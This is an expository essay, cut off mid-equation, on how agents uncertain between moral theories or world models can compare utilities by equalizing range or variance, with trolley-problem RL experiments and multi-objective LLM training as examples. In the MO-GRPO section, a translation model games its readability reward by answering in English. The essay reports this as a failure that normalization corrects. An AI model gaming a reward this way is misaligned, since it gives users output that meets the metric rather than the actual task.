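With only two options, every narrow statistical method gives the same answer. All it can detect is which option each theory ranks higher, so the option with more credence behind it wins, however small its advantage. This can produce cycles. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, three theories assign these values:

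| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent picks Y over X because Y is better according to R and T, which have a total credence of 0.7. It picks Z over Y, also with a total credence of 0.7 in favor, and X over Z with 0.6, so each option loses to one of the others.

An agent with cyclical preferences might pay to trade X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, and end up holding X again, but with less money. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord doubt that such an agent would be so easy to exploit, citing an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Gustafsson replies that Ahmed's argument fails if the agent does even a little backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and reasoning back from there.

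Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think the more important objection to narrow methods is that they can't represent differences in stakes between decisions. Whether to tell a lie may matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kant's ethics. A narrow method gives both theories the same range in that decision, and gives them that same range when millions of lives are at stake.

Their broad method equalizes the *expected* range over all the sets of options that the agent might face. Suppose A, B and C are always available and D has an even chance of being available. W's expected range is then 1500 and N's is 10, so k is 1/150 and the agent picks B whether or not D is available. D affects the choice only through the probability that it will be available. If that probability were above 5/6, the agent would pick A in both cases.

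Broad methods are harder to use because an agent can usually tell where an option falls among those in front of it, but not among all the options it might ever have. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this because they want to define the right choice, not to provide a practical procedure for finding it. *Moral Uncertainty*, which two of them wrote with Bykvist, gives more weight to practicality and tentatively favours narrow methods. It also argues that narrow methods deal better with theories that leave some options incomparable.

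The disagreement matters less for an agent that picks one complete policy at the start, because that policy covers all its later decisions. But such an agent still has to decide which policies to include. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objects that it shouldn't be possible to favour one theory by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to its rival. The commenter also sees a reason to include them, since an agent might want to fix the rate before finding out what is possible. For example, if D was never feasible, it seems wrong for it to lower W's influence, but if the agent didn't know that at first, removing D later changes the rate for no good reason.

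### How much each option counts

Any method that uses an average needs a weight for each option. The average utility of the four policies in W is 137.5. If the agent could carry out D in two equally harmful ways and listed them separately, the average would fall to −90, although nothing important had changed.

*Moral Uncertainty* remedies this with a *measure*, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If D has size 1/4 and the agent divides it in two, the parts might have size 1/8 each, and the average stays the same. A measure also allows for infinitely many options, as long as their sizes still add up to 1.

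Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base the measure on the agent's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities it would assign before receiving any evidence. These never change, so the exchange rate stays fixed. If the measure were instead the agent's current credences about which options it will face, the exchange rate would change whenever the agent learned something or made a decision. The three warn that the agent could then be required to choose an option while knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen another.

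A fixed prior makes one agent consistent over time but doesn't make different agents agree. Two agents could have the same utilities and the same credences in N and W and still set different exchange rates because one started out thinking that policies like D were common. On some accounts of probability, reason alone determines the correct prior, but on others an agent's prior is just a fact about its psychology, and so is any exchange rate based on it.

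### Three uses for a rescaled utility

It is not obvious what an agent is claiming when it gives two models the same range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible aims, without deciding among them:

- *Describing how theories really compare.* The gap between the best and worst options would really be equally large on every theory.
- *Correcting for influence.* One theory's stakes might really be larger, but the agent scales them down to stop that theory from deciding everything. A society might do the same with a "utility monster", a person whose desires are so strong that they would otherwise settle every collective decision.
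- *Imposing a scale where none exists.* In range voting, each voter gives every candidate a score from, say, 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Nobody has to believe that one voter's 10 represents the same strength of feeling as another's.

The descriptive aim is hard to defend. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but is certain how the two compare if both do. One option would produce pleasure worth 100, and another accomplishments worth 200. Abel also believes that the worth of each good, if it has value, doesn't depend on whether the other does. Equalizing ranges assigns 100 to the best option under both the pleasure-only and accomplishment-only theories, which contradicts his belief that the accomplishments would be worth twice as much as the pleasure. Another character, Beth, is certain that pleasure and accomplishment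 can't be compared, but the method compares them anyway.

A third character, Mersault, comes to believe that less and less is at stake until he is indifferent to everything. If the gaps between options halve each year, rescaling restores them to full size each time, so his view keeps the same influence. Once he is indifferent, the gaps are zero and his view suddenly has no influence. World models have the same problem. If C saved one distant life instead of 1000, and the other utilities in W shrank in proportion, the rescaled table would be identical. The agent would give W's tiny stakes as much weight as the original ones, and would ignore W only if its actions there made no difference.

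So the method suits an agent that has no better way to compare N and W. An agent that values every life equally in both models already has a rate of 1, and C is its best policy. Equalizing ranges replaces that rate with 1/200, which treats a distant life as worth a two-hundredth of a nearby one. The agent might accept this to limit W's influence, but by its own values it would give up a great many lives in expectation.

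### Lockhart's rule and the charge of arbitrariness

Economists call this method the *zero-one rule* when they apply it to people, because it assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to the best. Ted Lockhart proposed a narrow version for ethics in 2000. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, each theory's best available act should count as equally right, and so should each theory's worst, unless the theory rates all the available acts as equally right. Sepielli criticized this equal treatment of moral theories on grounds of stakes.

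*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates Lockhart's principle with two equally probable theories. Options X, Y and Z have values of 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. Without rescaling, Z has the highest expected value at 50, followed by Y at 49.5 and X at 5. Lockhart's principle rescales the second theory's values to 0, 9 and 10, so Y has the highest expected value at 9, while X and Z each have 5. This result is attractive because Y is nearly the best option on both theories.

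Lockhart defends the principle as one of "fair competition among moral theories", similar to counting every citizen's vote equally however strongly they feel. A theory can't be treated unfairly in the way a citizen can, but MacAskill argues that the idea makes more sense when there is no fact about how theories compare, because there are then no real differences in stakes for it to ignore. The aim is to avoid favouring one theory through an arbitrary choice of unit.

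Equal treatment doesn't have to mean equal ranges. *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli 2013) objects that Lockhart's principle makes the ranking of two acts depend on which others are available, can value the same act inconsistently, and can recommend a course of action that is worse than another according to every theory. Most of these faults come from the principle's narrowness, and a broad version would avoid them. But Sepielli also calls the principle arbitrary, and asks why one should equalize the gap between best and worst instead of the gap between best and average. Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about the zero-one rule in 1970, pointing out that one could just as well assign 0 to a person's worst alternative and 1 to the sum of the utilities of all their alternatives. If everyone has the same number of alternatives, this equalizes the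 gap between average and worst.

The alternatives lead to different choices among the four policies, counting each policy equally:

| Gap that is equal in N and W | Value of one W unit, in N units | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best to worst | 0.0050 | A |
| Best to average | 0.0064 | B |
| Average to worst | 0.0040 | A |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think we can answer the charge of arbitrariness by defining equal influence precisely and seeing which method follows. One such definition leads to equalising range, but they favour others that lead to equalising variance.

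### Why Sophie may not lie to a murderer

They object to equal ranges mainly because the range depends only on the two most extreme options. They describe Sophie, who has credence 0.01 in an absolutist theory that divides acts into permissible and forbidden, with little difference between acts in the same group. She has credence 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family only by lying.

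According to the absolutist theory, lying drops her from the top of the scale to the bottom, a loss of the whole range. According to utilitarianism, saving a family of four gains about 4 lives on a scale of 20 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the range. Weighted by her credences, the loss from lying is 0.01 and the gain is about 0.0000000002, so she must let her family die. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note that the same holds even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. The loss would then be about 50 times the gain.

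The case is a serious problem for the broad version of the method, which makes Sophie refuse a lie that would save four people, but not for the narrow one. If she equalized ranges within this decision alone, lying would win by 0.99 to 0.01. But she would also tell any lie that saved her a minute's walk, because the narrow version would treat the minute as equal to the wrong of lying.

Large worlds can lose influence in the same way as Sophie's utilitarianism. Suppose the agent might also have two more policies, one that saves a billion distant lives and one that destroys a billion, both worth 0 in N. W's range rises to 2 billion, and k falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹. In an ordinary choice between A and B, the agent would then pick A unless its credence in N were below about 1.4 in a million. W has almost no influence on everyday decisions because so much could be at stake in it, which is the reverse of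 swamping.

Paul Christiano makes a related objection in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He thinks equal ranges would let very remote possibilities determine the agent's behaviour, and would give overwhelming weight to any theory on which nothing very bad can happen. Such a theory has a narrow range, so rescaling stretches its small gains. Christiano suggests anchoring the scale to the value of a dollar instead. Armstrong replies that a dollar's current value is a purely local feature, so two nearly identical utility functions could get very different weights. He adds that using the expected utilities of policies makes the extremes less remote than Christiano fears, because the agent could choose those policies.

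Christiano answers that most real decisions are local too. But he also found a flaw in the dollar method if the agent keeps updating it. Under some theories, each extra dollar spent on the theory's aims does less good than the last. As the agent spends less on those aims, the next dollar becomes more valuable, so the method lowers the theory's weight to compensate. The agent then spends even less, until it spends nothing.

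### Armstrong's case for equal ranges

Armstrong admits that the group's search for a clearly superior method failed, in a sense. But he was surprised to find that equal range, which he calls the "dumbest" of the methods they studied, had the best formal properties. He compares it with equalizing the gap from average to best, the gap from worst to average, the variance, and the average difference between two policies. Only equal range has all of these properties:

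- *Duplicated policies make no difference.* Listing D five times leaves W's best and worst utilities at 1000 and −1000.
- *A utility function and its negative get the same scale.* If an agent has equal credence in a model and in its exact reverse, the two cancel out and it is indifferent among all its policies.
- *Worlds that differ only in irrelevant detail merge.* Suppose an agent can do something worth 1 or something worth 0, but will first see whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. It now has four policies, because it can make its choice depend on the colour. If the colours are equally likely, the policies have expected utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The range is still 1.

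The third property matters most to Armstrong, because agents constantly observe things irrelevant to their goals, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. If such details could change the exchange rate, the agent could never safely ignore them. Variance and average difference both lack this property.

The advantage in handling duplicates is less impressive, since any of the other methods can deal with them by using a measure. Variance also treats a function and its negative alike. None of the methods prevents an unwanted option such as D from changing the choice. According to Armstrong, no method of this kind can prevent this while respecting unanimous preferences, unless it lets one utility function dictate every choice.

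All these methods agree in one situation, and Armstrong (2017) argues in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* that they are right. In his example, an agent has five strategies and is unsure which of two utility functions is its own. After rescaling, both functions contain the same values, −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, but assign them to the strategies in a different order. The agent can therefore think of itself as having one utility function over five results and being unsure which strategy leads to which result. This is ordinary factual uncertainty, so the agent can maximize expected utility.

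Cotton-Barratt suspected in a comment that this got "something for nothing", and that matching the strategies to the results differently would change the recommendation. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation. The argument doesn't apply to N and W, because C and D have equal utilities in N but no two policies do in W, so no rescaling makes their values match. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* also questions the assumption that strategies are interchangeable labels. Real strategies have structure, such as "do this if you see red and that if you see blue", which arbitrary reshuffling destroys.

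### From a random policy to the best one

Despite these results, Armstrong's favorite method is to equalize the gap between the average policy and the best one. The average is what the agent could expect if it picked a policy at random, and he sees an agent's whole job as moving from a random outcome to the best one. The gap also measures how much an agent that would otherwise act at random would gain from learning its utility function. The worst policy has no comparable role, and Armstrong worries that including it would invite extortion, since others might use threats to manipulate an agent whose exchange rate depends on how bad things could get.

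For N and W, the average utilities are 4.5 and 137.5, and the gaps to the best policy are 5.5 and 862.5. Dividing the first gap by the second gives the rate of 0.0064 in the table above. B wins with 6.2 to A's 6, and it still wins if D is unavailable. But the average depends on how the agent counts its policies. Without a measure over the policies, listing D five times would lower the rate to 0.0054 and make A the winner.

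The method also treats good and bad extremes differently. Suppose there are 100 policies, and two rival models both value 99 of them at 0. The last is worth 1 in one model and −1 in the other. In the first model, the average is 0.01 and the best is 1, so the gap is 0.99. In the second, the average is −0.01 and the best is 0, so the gap is only 0.01. Equalizing the gaps makes the harm count 99 times as much as the benefit, so under this method the agent should take the last policy only if it is more than 99% confident that the policy is good. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the method for this reason. They see no reason to treat unlikely but extremely bad options differently from unlikely but extremely good ones, and there is none in Armstrong's account of an agent's job.

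The asymmetry comes partly from using a randomly chosen policy as the starting point, since few agents would ever choose a policy at random. One suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's post was to measure from the policy the agent actually follows. But a theory that does well then has a smaller gap left to close, so its weight goes up and it does better still. Another suggestion was to pick a theory at random and follow the policy it ranks highest. If the agent picks between N and W according to its credences, the starting point is a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. D has no part in the starting point because it isn't best in either model, and the rate is 4/600, which favours B. In the example with 100 policies, the agent would take the last policy whenever its credence that the policy was good was above a half.

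But this starting point makes the exchange rate depend on the credences. If the agent's credence in W fell from 40% to 1%, the rate would fall from about 1/150 to about 1/9900. W would lose influence both because it had become less likely and because each of its units had become worth less.

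## Giving each model an equal variance

The *variance* of a utility function is the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean, so it depends on every option, whereas the range depends only on the best and worst. The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, is in the same unit as the utilities. An agent can therefore divide each model's utilities by their standard deviation, weight the results by its credence in each model and add them up. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively conclude in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this is the best method of its kind.

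In N, the four policies have a mean utility of 4.5 and differ from it by 5.5, 3.5, −4.5 and −4.5. The squares of these differences add up to 83, so the variance is 20.75 and the standard deviation is about 4.56. In W, the standard deviation is about 746. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the results are:

| Policy | N, in standard deviations | W, in standard deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0 | 1.32 |
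| B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| C | 0 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | −0.54 |

Policy B wins, whereas A won when the agent equalized ranges. The exchange rate k is 4.56/746, or about 0.0061, which is just above the 0.0055 at which B overtakes A. If D becomes unavailable, k rises to about 0.0106 and B still wins.

Like giving each model an equal range, this method ignores the absolute size of the stakes. Baker rejects statistical normalization, arguing that it prevents swamping only by making the agent insensitive to stakes.

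### When extreme options are rare

The main complaint about equal ranges was that a few extreme options could make everything else in a theory seem trivial. Equalizing variances instead reduces this effect. Suppose there are 100 options. One theory gives half of them 1 and the other half 0, much as Sophie's absolutist theory divides acts into permissible and forbidden. Another gives 98 options 0, one option 1 and one option −1. The gap between the best and worst options is 2 standard deviations in the first theory and 14.1 in the second, so equalizing variances makes the gap about seven times as large in the second theory, whereas equalizing ranges would make it the same size in both.

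Whether this lets Sophie lie to the murderer depends on how rare extreme options are. Suppose her absolutist theory forbids half of all options. Lying is then 2 standard deviations worse than not lying on that theory, or 0.02 after weighting by her 1% credence. Saving her family of four outweighs this only if the standard deviation of her utilitarian theory is below about 198 lives. But that theory allows for outcomes as good or as bad as ten billion lives, and variance averages squared deviations, which for these outcomes are around 10²⁰. The standard deviation stays below 198 only if fewer than about four in ten quadrillion options are that extreme.

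They might well be that rare among all the options Sophie could ever face, but not if the agent has a short list of policies and counts each one equally. When the agent added two policies to the original four, one saving a billion distant lives and the other destroying a billion, equal ranges gave a k of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Equal variances give 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is hardly an improvement.

### Distance from indifference

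Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base their case on what they call the principle of equal say, rather than on examples. The principle is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the agent's decisions, and they give two ways of making it precise.

One argument for equal variance uses distance from indifference. A theory that values all options equally is indifferent and has no influence. We can picture every theory starting there, with the same limit on how far it can move its values apart. Raising one option by 2 moves a theory twice as far as raising it by 1, and also changing the value of a second option moves it further still. On this account, theories have equal say if they end up equally far from indifference.

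With two options, we can draw this on a graph, using the value of one option as the horizontal coordinate and the value of the other as the vertical coordinate. The indifferent theories lie on the diagonal, where the coordinates are equal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord plot three theories:

| Values of the two options | Nearest indifferent theory | Distance | Standard deviation | Values after rescaling |
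|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 1 | −1.5 and −1.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 | −2.5 and −0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 4.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.5 |

Rescaling moves the theories that are far from the diagonal closer to it and moves the one that is close farther away, without changing their means. Afterwards, all three have a standard deviation of 1 and are equally far from the diagonal.

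The same works for any finite number of options n. If the options have values x₁ to xₙ, the squared distance to a theory that values everything at a is

(x₁ − a)² + (x₂ − a)² + … + (xₙ − a)²

This is smallest when a is the mean, where it equals n times the variance. The distance is therefore the standard deviation multiplied by √n. The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out the √n, which is harmless when the set of options is fixed, because it affects every theory equally. The omission would matter to an agent that averaged distances over choices with different numbers of options, because the √n gives more weight to choices with more options.

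This argument assumes that distance means straight-line distance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider two alternatives. One adds up the differences without squaring them, and the closest indifferent theory is then at the median of the values. Equalizing this distance equalizes the *mean absolute deviation*, the average gap between an option and the median. The other alternative counts only the largest difference. The closest indifferent theory is then halfway between best and worst, and the distance is half the range. For N and W, the three give:

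| Measure of distance | What it equalizes | Distance in N | Distance in W | k | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Variance | 9.11 | 1492 | 0.0061 | B |
| Sum of differences | Mean absolute deviation | 18 | 2550 | 0.0071 | B |
| Largest difference | Range | 5 | 1000 | 0.0050 | A |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct. In its favour, they point out that it is the only measure in its family that treats all directions in the space alike. This makes the geometry simpler, but it is hard to see why a theory's influence should depend on that. The argument does exclude the methods that use the gap from average to best or from average to worst, but it leaves range as a candidate, even though the case of Sophie was supposed to count against range.

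### The value of a decisive vote

Their other argument borrows from the theory of voting. A person's *voting power* is the chance that their vote decides an election, if all the ways that other people could vote are equally likely. Credences, unlike votes, can be arbitrarily small, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what happens when the agent gives a theory a tiny amount of credence without knowing what its other credences will be.

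Suppose the agent's other theories together favour option X over option Y by an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100. The agent then gives 1% credence to a theory that assigns X 10 more utility than Y. This adds about 0.1 in favour of X, so it changes the decision only if Y was ahead by less than 0.1, which has a probability of about 1 in 2000. If the theory assigns X 20 more utility than Y, the probability is about 1 in 1000.

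A theory's chance of deciding between two options is therefore proportional to the difference between the utilities it assigns them. Choices among three or more options reduce to this case, because a tiny credence is far less likely to affect the ranking of three options at once than of two. Giving theories an equal chance of being decisive means equalizing the *mean absolute difference*, the average size of the difference in utility between two options picked at random. For N and W, this gives a k of about 0.0058, and B ranks first.

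But some decisions matter more than others by a theory's own standards. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that, for a utilitarian theory, deciding whether to prick someone with a pin matters much less than deciding whether to let a million people die. In the example, the theory with a gap of 10 gains 10 when it is decisive, so its expected gain is 10/2000, or 0.005. The theory with a gap of 20 has an expected gain of 20/1000, or 0.02. Doubling the gap doubles both the chance of being decisive and the gain, so the expected gain is proportional to the square of the gap. The average squared gap between two options picked at random is twice the variance. If influence is weighted by its value, giving theories equal influence therefore means giving them equal variance.

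The full proof assumes that the agent's prior uncertainty favours no option over any other, and that the chance of one option being available doesn't depend on which others are. It also assumes that each theory's gains are measured in the same normalized unit that the agent uses to make decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that, under these assumptions, only variance normalization gives every theory the same expected gain.

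This requirement treats one normalized unit of gain as equally important in every theory, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish. Measuring each gain as a share of the theory's range would also avoid depending on the theory's arbitrary unit, but it would make k about 0.0075.

Armstrong mentions another result in favour of variance, which he credits to Cotton-Barratt and says he didn't fully understand. It says that, in certain circumstances, someone who has no information about the other utility functions can't give their own more influence by misreporting it. Part of the reason may be that, with the variance fixed, exaggerating one gap between utilities means shrinking the rest.

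Variance is also easy to estimate. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* recommends some form of variance because an agent often can't list all its policies but can estimate variance from a random sample. A random sample could easily miss the best or worst policy, which would make an estimate of the range badly wrong.

Squaring can make the variance infinite even when the average is finite, however. Suppose W contains infinitely many options worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, which make up 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on of the total. The average value is finite, but each option adds 3 to the average of the squares, so the variance is infinite. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave W with no influence. The mean absolute difference is finite in this case and would still give a usable exchange rate.

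### Duplicated options

Variance depends on how the agent counts its options. Suppose it lists policy D as three policies that differ only trivially. There are now six policies, and the standard deviations are 4.28 in N and 812 in W. A's total rises to 1.40 and B's to 1.39. The agent switches to A because it changed how it described D, an option it would never choose.

A measure that gives D a fixed size solves this problem, but the agent must still choose that size. If A, B and C split the remainder equally, B wins as long as D has less than about 42% of the total, and A wins above that. Dividing D into three doesn't determine whether its share should be 25% or 50%. The agent can determine the share if it has a principled prior over its options, but not if it has only a list of policies.

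### Indistinguishable worlds

Variance also fails to merge worlds that differ only in irrelevant detail, which was Armstrong's main objection to it. Suppose the agent will learn which of several situations it is in before it acts. Let p be the probability of one situation and σ² the variance of the utilities of the acts available in it. A complete plan specifies an act for each situation. If every plan counts equally, the choices in different situations are independent, so this situation contributes p²σ² to the variance of the plans' expected utilities.

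Two situations that each have probability p and differ only in the colour of a distant star, which nobody cares about, therefore contribute a total of 2p²σ² to the variance. If the agent treats them as a single situation with probability 2p, they contribute (2p)²σ², or 4p²σ², which is twice as much.

If this happened equally to every model, the exchange rate would stay the same. But the irrelevant details may be concentrated in situations where only one model has anything at stake. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two choices. In one, N values the better act 2 units above the other, and W is indifferent. In the other, N prefers one act by 1 unit of its utility and W prefers the other act by 1 unit of its own. Now suppose the first choice can come in 100 equally likely colours:

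| | Variance in N | Variance in W | Credence at which W decides the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colours | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | above 31% |
| 100 colours | 0.0650 | 0.0625 | above 49.5% |

In the second choice, an agent with 40% credence in W would follow W if it ignored the colours and N if it took note of them. But the colours appear only in the first choice, where the models don't disagree.

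A measure over plans could prevent this, but only by giving no weight to plans that respond to the colour, so that the choices in indistinguishable situations always match. A measure that favours simple plans would help somewhat, because ignoring the colour is simpler than responding to it. Still, the agent would need to know in advance which details are irrelevant, and a utility function to which it gives very little credence might depend on the colour of stars.

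The broad method, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer, is a better remedy. It averages the variance over the choices the agent might face, so a choice with probability p contributes pσ² rather than p²σ². Two indistinguishable situations, each with probability p, together contribute 2pσ², the same as a single situation with probability 2p. In the example, the threshold stays at 31% however many colours there are. The agent can still choose among complete plans after setting the exchange rate this way. Armstrong's objection therefore rules out taking the variance over complete plans, but not variance normalization in general. The broad method still needs a measure to deal with duplicated options within a choice.

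### Trolley problems in a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested variance normalization in simple simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the reward with the choiceworthiness functions of two moral theories. The utilitarian function counted every person harmed, while the deontological function counted only harm that the agent caused.

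The worlds were versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A trolley moves one square to the right at each step and will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In the basic version, the agent can stand on a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. In other versions, the agent can push a large man onto the track, and in some of these it must first deceive a guard. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent for 10 million steps, varying its credences and drawing X at random between 1 and 10. They plotted what each agent did for 300 ways of dividing its credence and 300 values of X.

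They compared two methods. In *variance voting*, the agent estimates each action's future choiceworthiness according to each theory, divides the estimates by a standard deviation based on the average variance over the states it encounters, and weights the results by its credences. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and votes for or against actions within a limited budget. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

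Variance normalization is related to voting with equal budgets. Suppose each program's votes must be a shifted and rescaled copy of its own values, and each vote costs the square of its size. Subtracting the mean minimizes the cost, and spending the whole budget then determines the standard deviation. If the sequence of states is fixed, as Ecoffet and Lehman assume for simplicity, programs with equal budgets have equal average variances. This gives variance normalization some support without requiring a choice of distance, but the result depends on how votes are priced.

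#### Stakes and compromise

In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Each program spent its whole budget on its preferred action because there was no later decision to save it for. When one budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row, the programs sometimes spent less on the first if little was at stake, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the number of people threatened.

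Every narrow method ignores the size of the gap when there are only two options, but variance voting was sensitive to X from the start because the agent averaged the variance over many trolley problems with different values of X, and so kept one exchange rate for all of them. If we treat each problem as a single choice, the agent should divert the trolley from two people only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 84%. For ten people, the threshold is about 37%.

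Another experiment offered a compromise. The agent could push the man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best action under both theories. Variance voting chose it over a wide range of credences. Nash voting chose it only because of small training errors, since the program with more credence behind it could always determine the outcome. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without information about which theory they were facing, Nash voting sometimes compromised.

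#### A doomsday button

Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added an action that would harm a great many people, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but its presence made the agent less willing to divert the trolley from X people to one. The extra action raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory much more than that of the deontological theory, so each person on the track counts for less. If we again treat the problem as a single choice, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from about 37% to about 78%.

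Nash voting was unaffected in this example. One could also delete any action that is worse than some other action according to every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the deleted action would return if a third theory, even one with a tiny credence, assigned doomsday a high utility. The broad method offers some protection if the agent's prior makes doomsday buttons rare.

#### Rates that depend on behaviour

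Acting over time caused further problems. When the agent had to lie to the guard before pushing the man, a standard learning method often led it to lie and then not push, which was worse than the alternatives under both theories. The method estimated the value of lying as if the utilitarian theory would also control the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by having the agent learn from the actions it would actually take.

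Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which variance voting never reaches a stable choice. Two theories with equal credence disagree about which of two paths to take, by 100 units each. Each path leads to a further choice, with different stakes for the two theories. On one path, the average variances are 1252 and 1300, so the first theory has slightly more influence and the agent switches to the other path. There the figures are reversed, and it switches back. The cycle arises because the exchange rate and the agent's choice depend on each other. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest letting the agent choose at random between the paths. An exchange rate based on a fixed prior would also end the cycle.

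In the other experiments, variance voting was mostly stable, while Nash voting often failed to reach an equilibrium. All these results are evidence about how the methods behave in tiny worlds with two hand-written theories and one training run per variant. But the doomsday result follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the training.

### Later work on moral uncertainty in machines

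Some later researchers have changed the weights or abandoned the weighted sum. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) rank the moral theories instead of giving them credences, and compare plans by the outcomes the agent would have reason to regret. *MoralityGym* (2026) provides a larger set of trolley-style tests. It counts a moral norm in a scenario only if at least two policies differ on it, which excludes norms with zero variance.

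*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) lets the credences vary with the action. In its example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a stock of insulin. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so it gives the utilitarian theory less weight when evaluating that action. As a result, the robot can choose an action that every theory ranks below the alternative, which variance voting never does. For example, if the utilitarian theory values the insulin at 10 and the patient at 9, and another theory values them at 2 and 1, both theories favor the insulin. But with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for the insulin and 0.5 each for the patient, the insulin scores 2.8 and the patient 5, so the robot saves the patient.

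Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds in each of them, and they don't think it necessarily counts against their approach. But there is another problem. Adding constants to the utilities makes no difference when the weights are the same for every action, but here it can determine the choice. If we subtract 9 from both utilitarian values and 1 from both of the others, the insulin gets 1 and the patient 0, so the robot saves the insulin.

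### Variance in the training of language models

The same arithmetic has become common in training language models, where developers often want to combine several measures of quality. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's scores and reinforces the answers with above-average totals. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the score with the highest variance can dominate this total, so they divide each score by its standard deviation over the sampled answers before adding. If the scores are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the total.

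In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model got a nearly perfect readability score by answering in English. When the two scores were given equal variance, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. An AI judge preferred these translations to those the model produced before this training 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's translations.

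This is good evidence that equal variances can stop one measure from dominating. It is weaker evidence about rival world models, because accuracy and readability are both imperfect measures of a single goal, a good translation, and the judge could check whether the balance between them achieved that goal. Nobody can make a similar check on the balance between N and W.

*GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each score separately within a group of answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a setting in TRL, a software library for training language models. These methods are narrow because they set a new scale for every prompt. A score that is the same for every answer has no influence, a convention that *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states explicitly. But the slightest difference between answers would give that score full influence.

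*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the broad method. Before training, it estimates the mean and standard deviation of each score from a large sample of the model's answers, then keeps them fixed. This prevents the scale from changing with each prompt or with the model's behaviour, as it did in Ecoffet and Lehman's cycling example. But the scale still reflects the answers the model gave before training, even after it has learned to give very different ones.

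## Bounding utility so that large worlds cannot dominate

Normalization divides each model's utilities by a finite number, such as their range or standard deviation. If a utility function is *unbounded*, meaning that its values have no upper or lower limit, that number may not exist. Suppose that for every whole number n, the agent has a policy that would save n lives in W. Then no policy is best, so the utilities have no finite range. The variance can also be infinite, as it was for the options worth 2, 4, 8 and so on.

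Even one policy can cause trouble if the agent doesn't know how large W is. Suppose that, if W is correct, it has 2 planets with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and in general 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. If policy C saves one life on every planet, its expected utility in W is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

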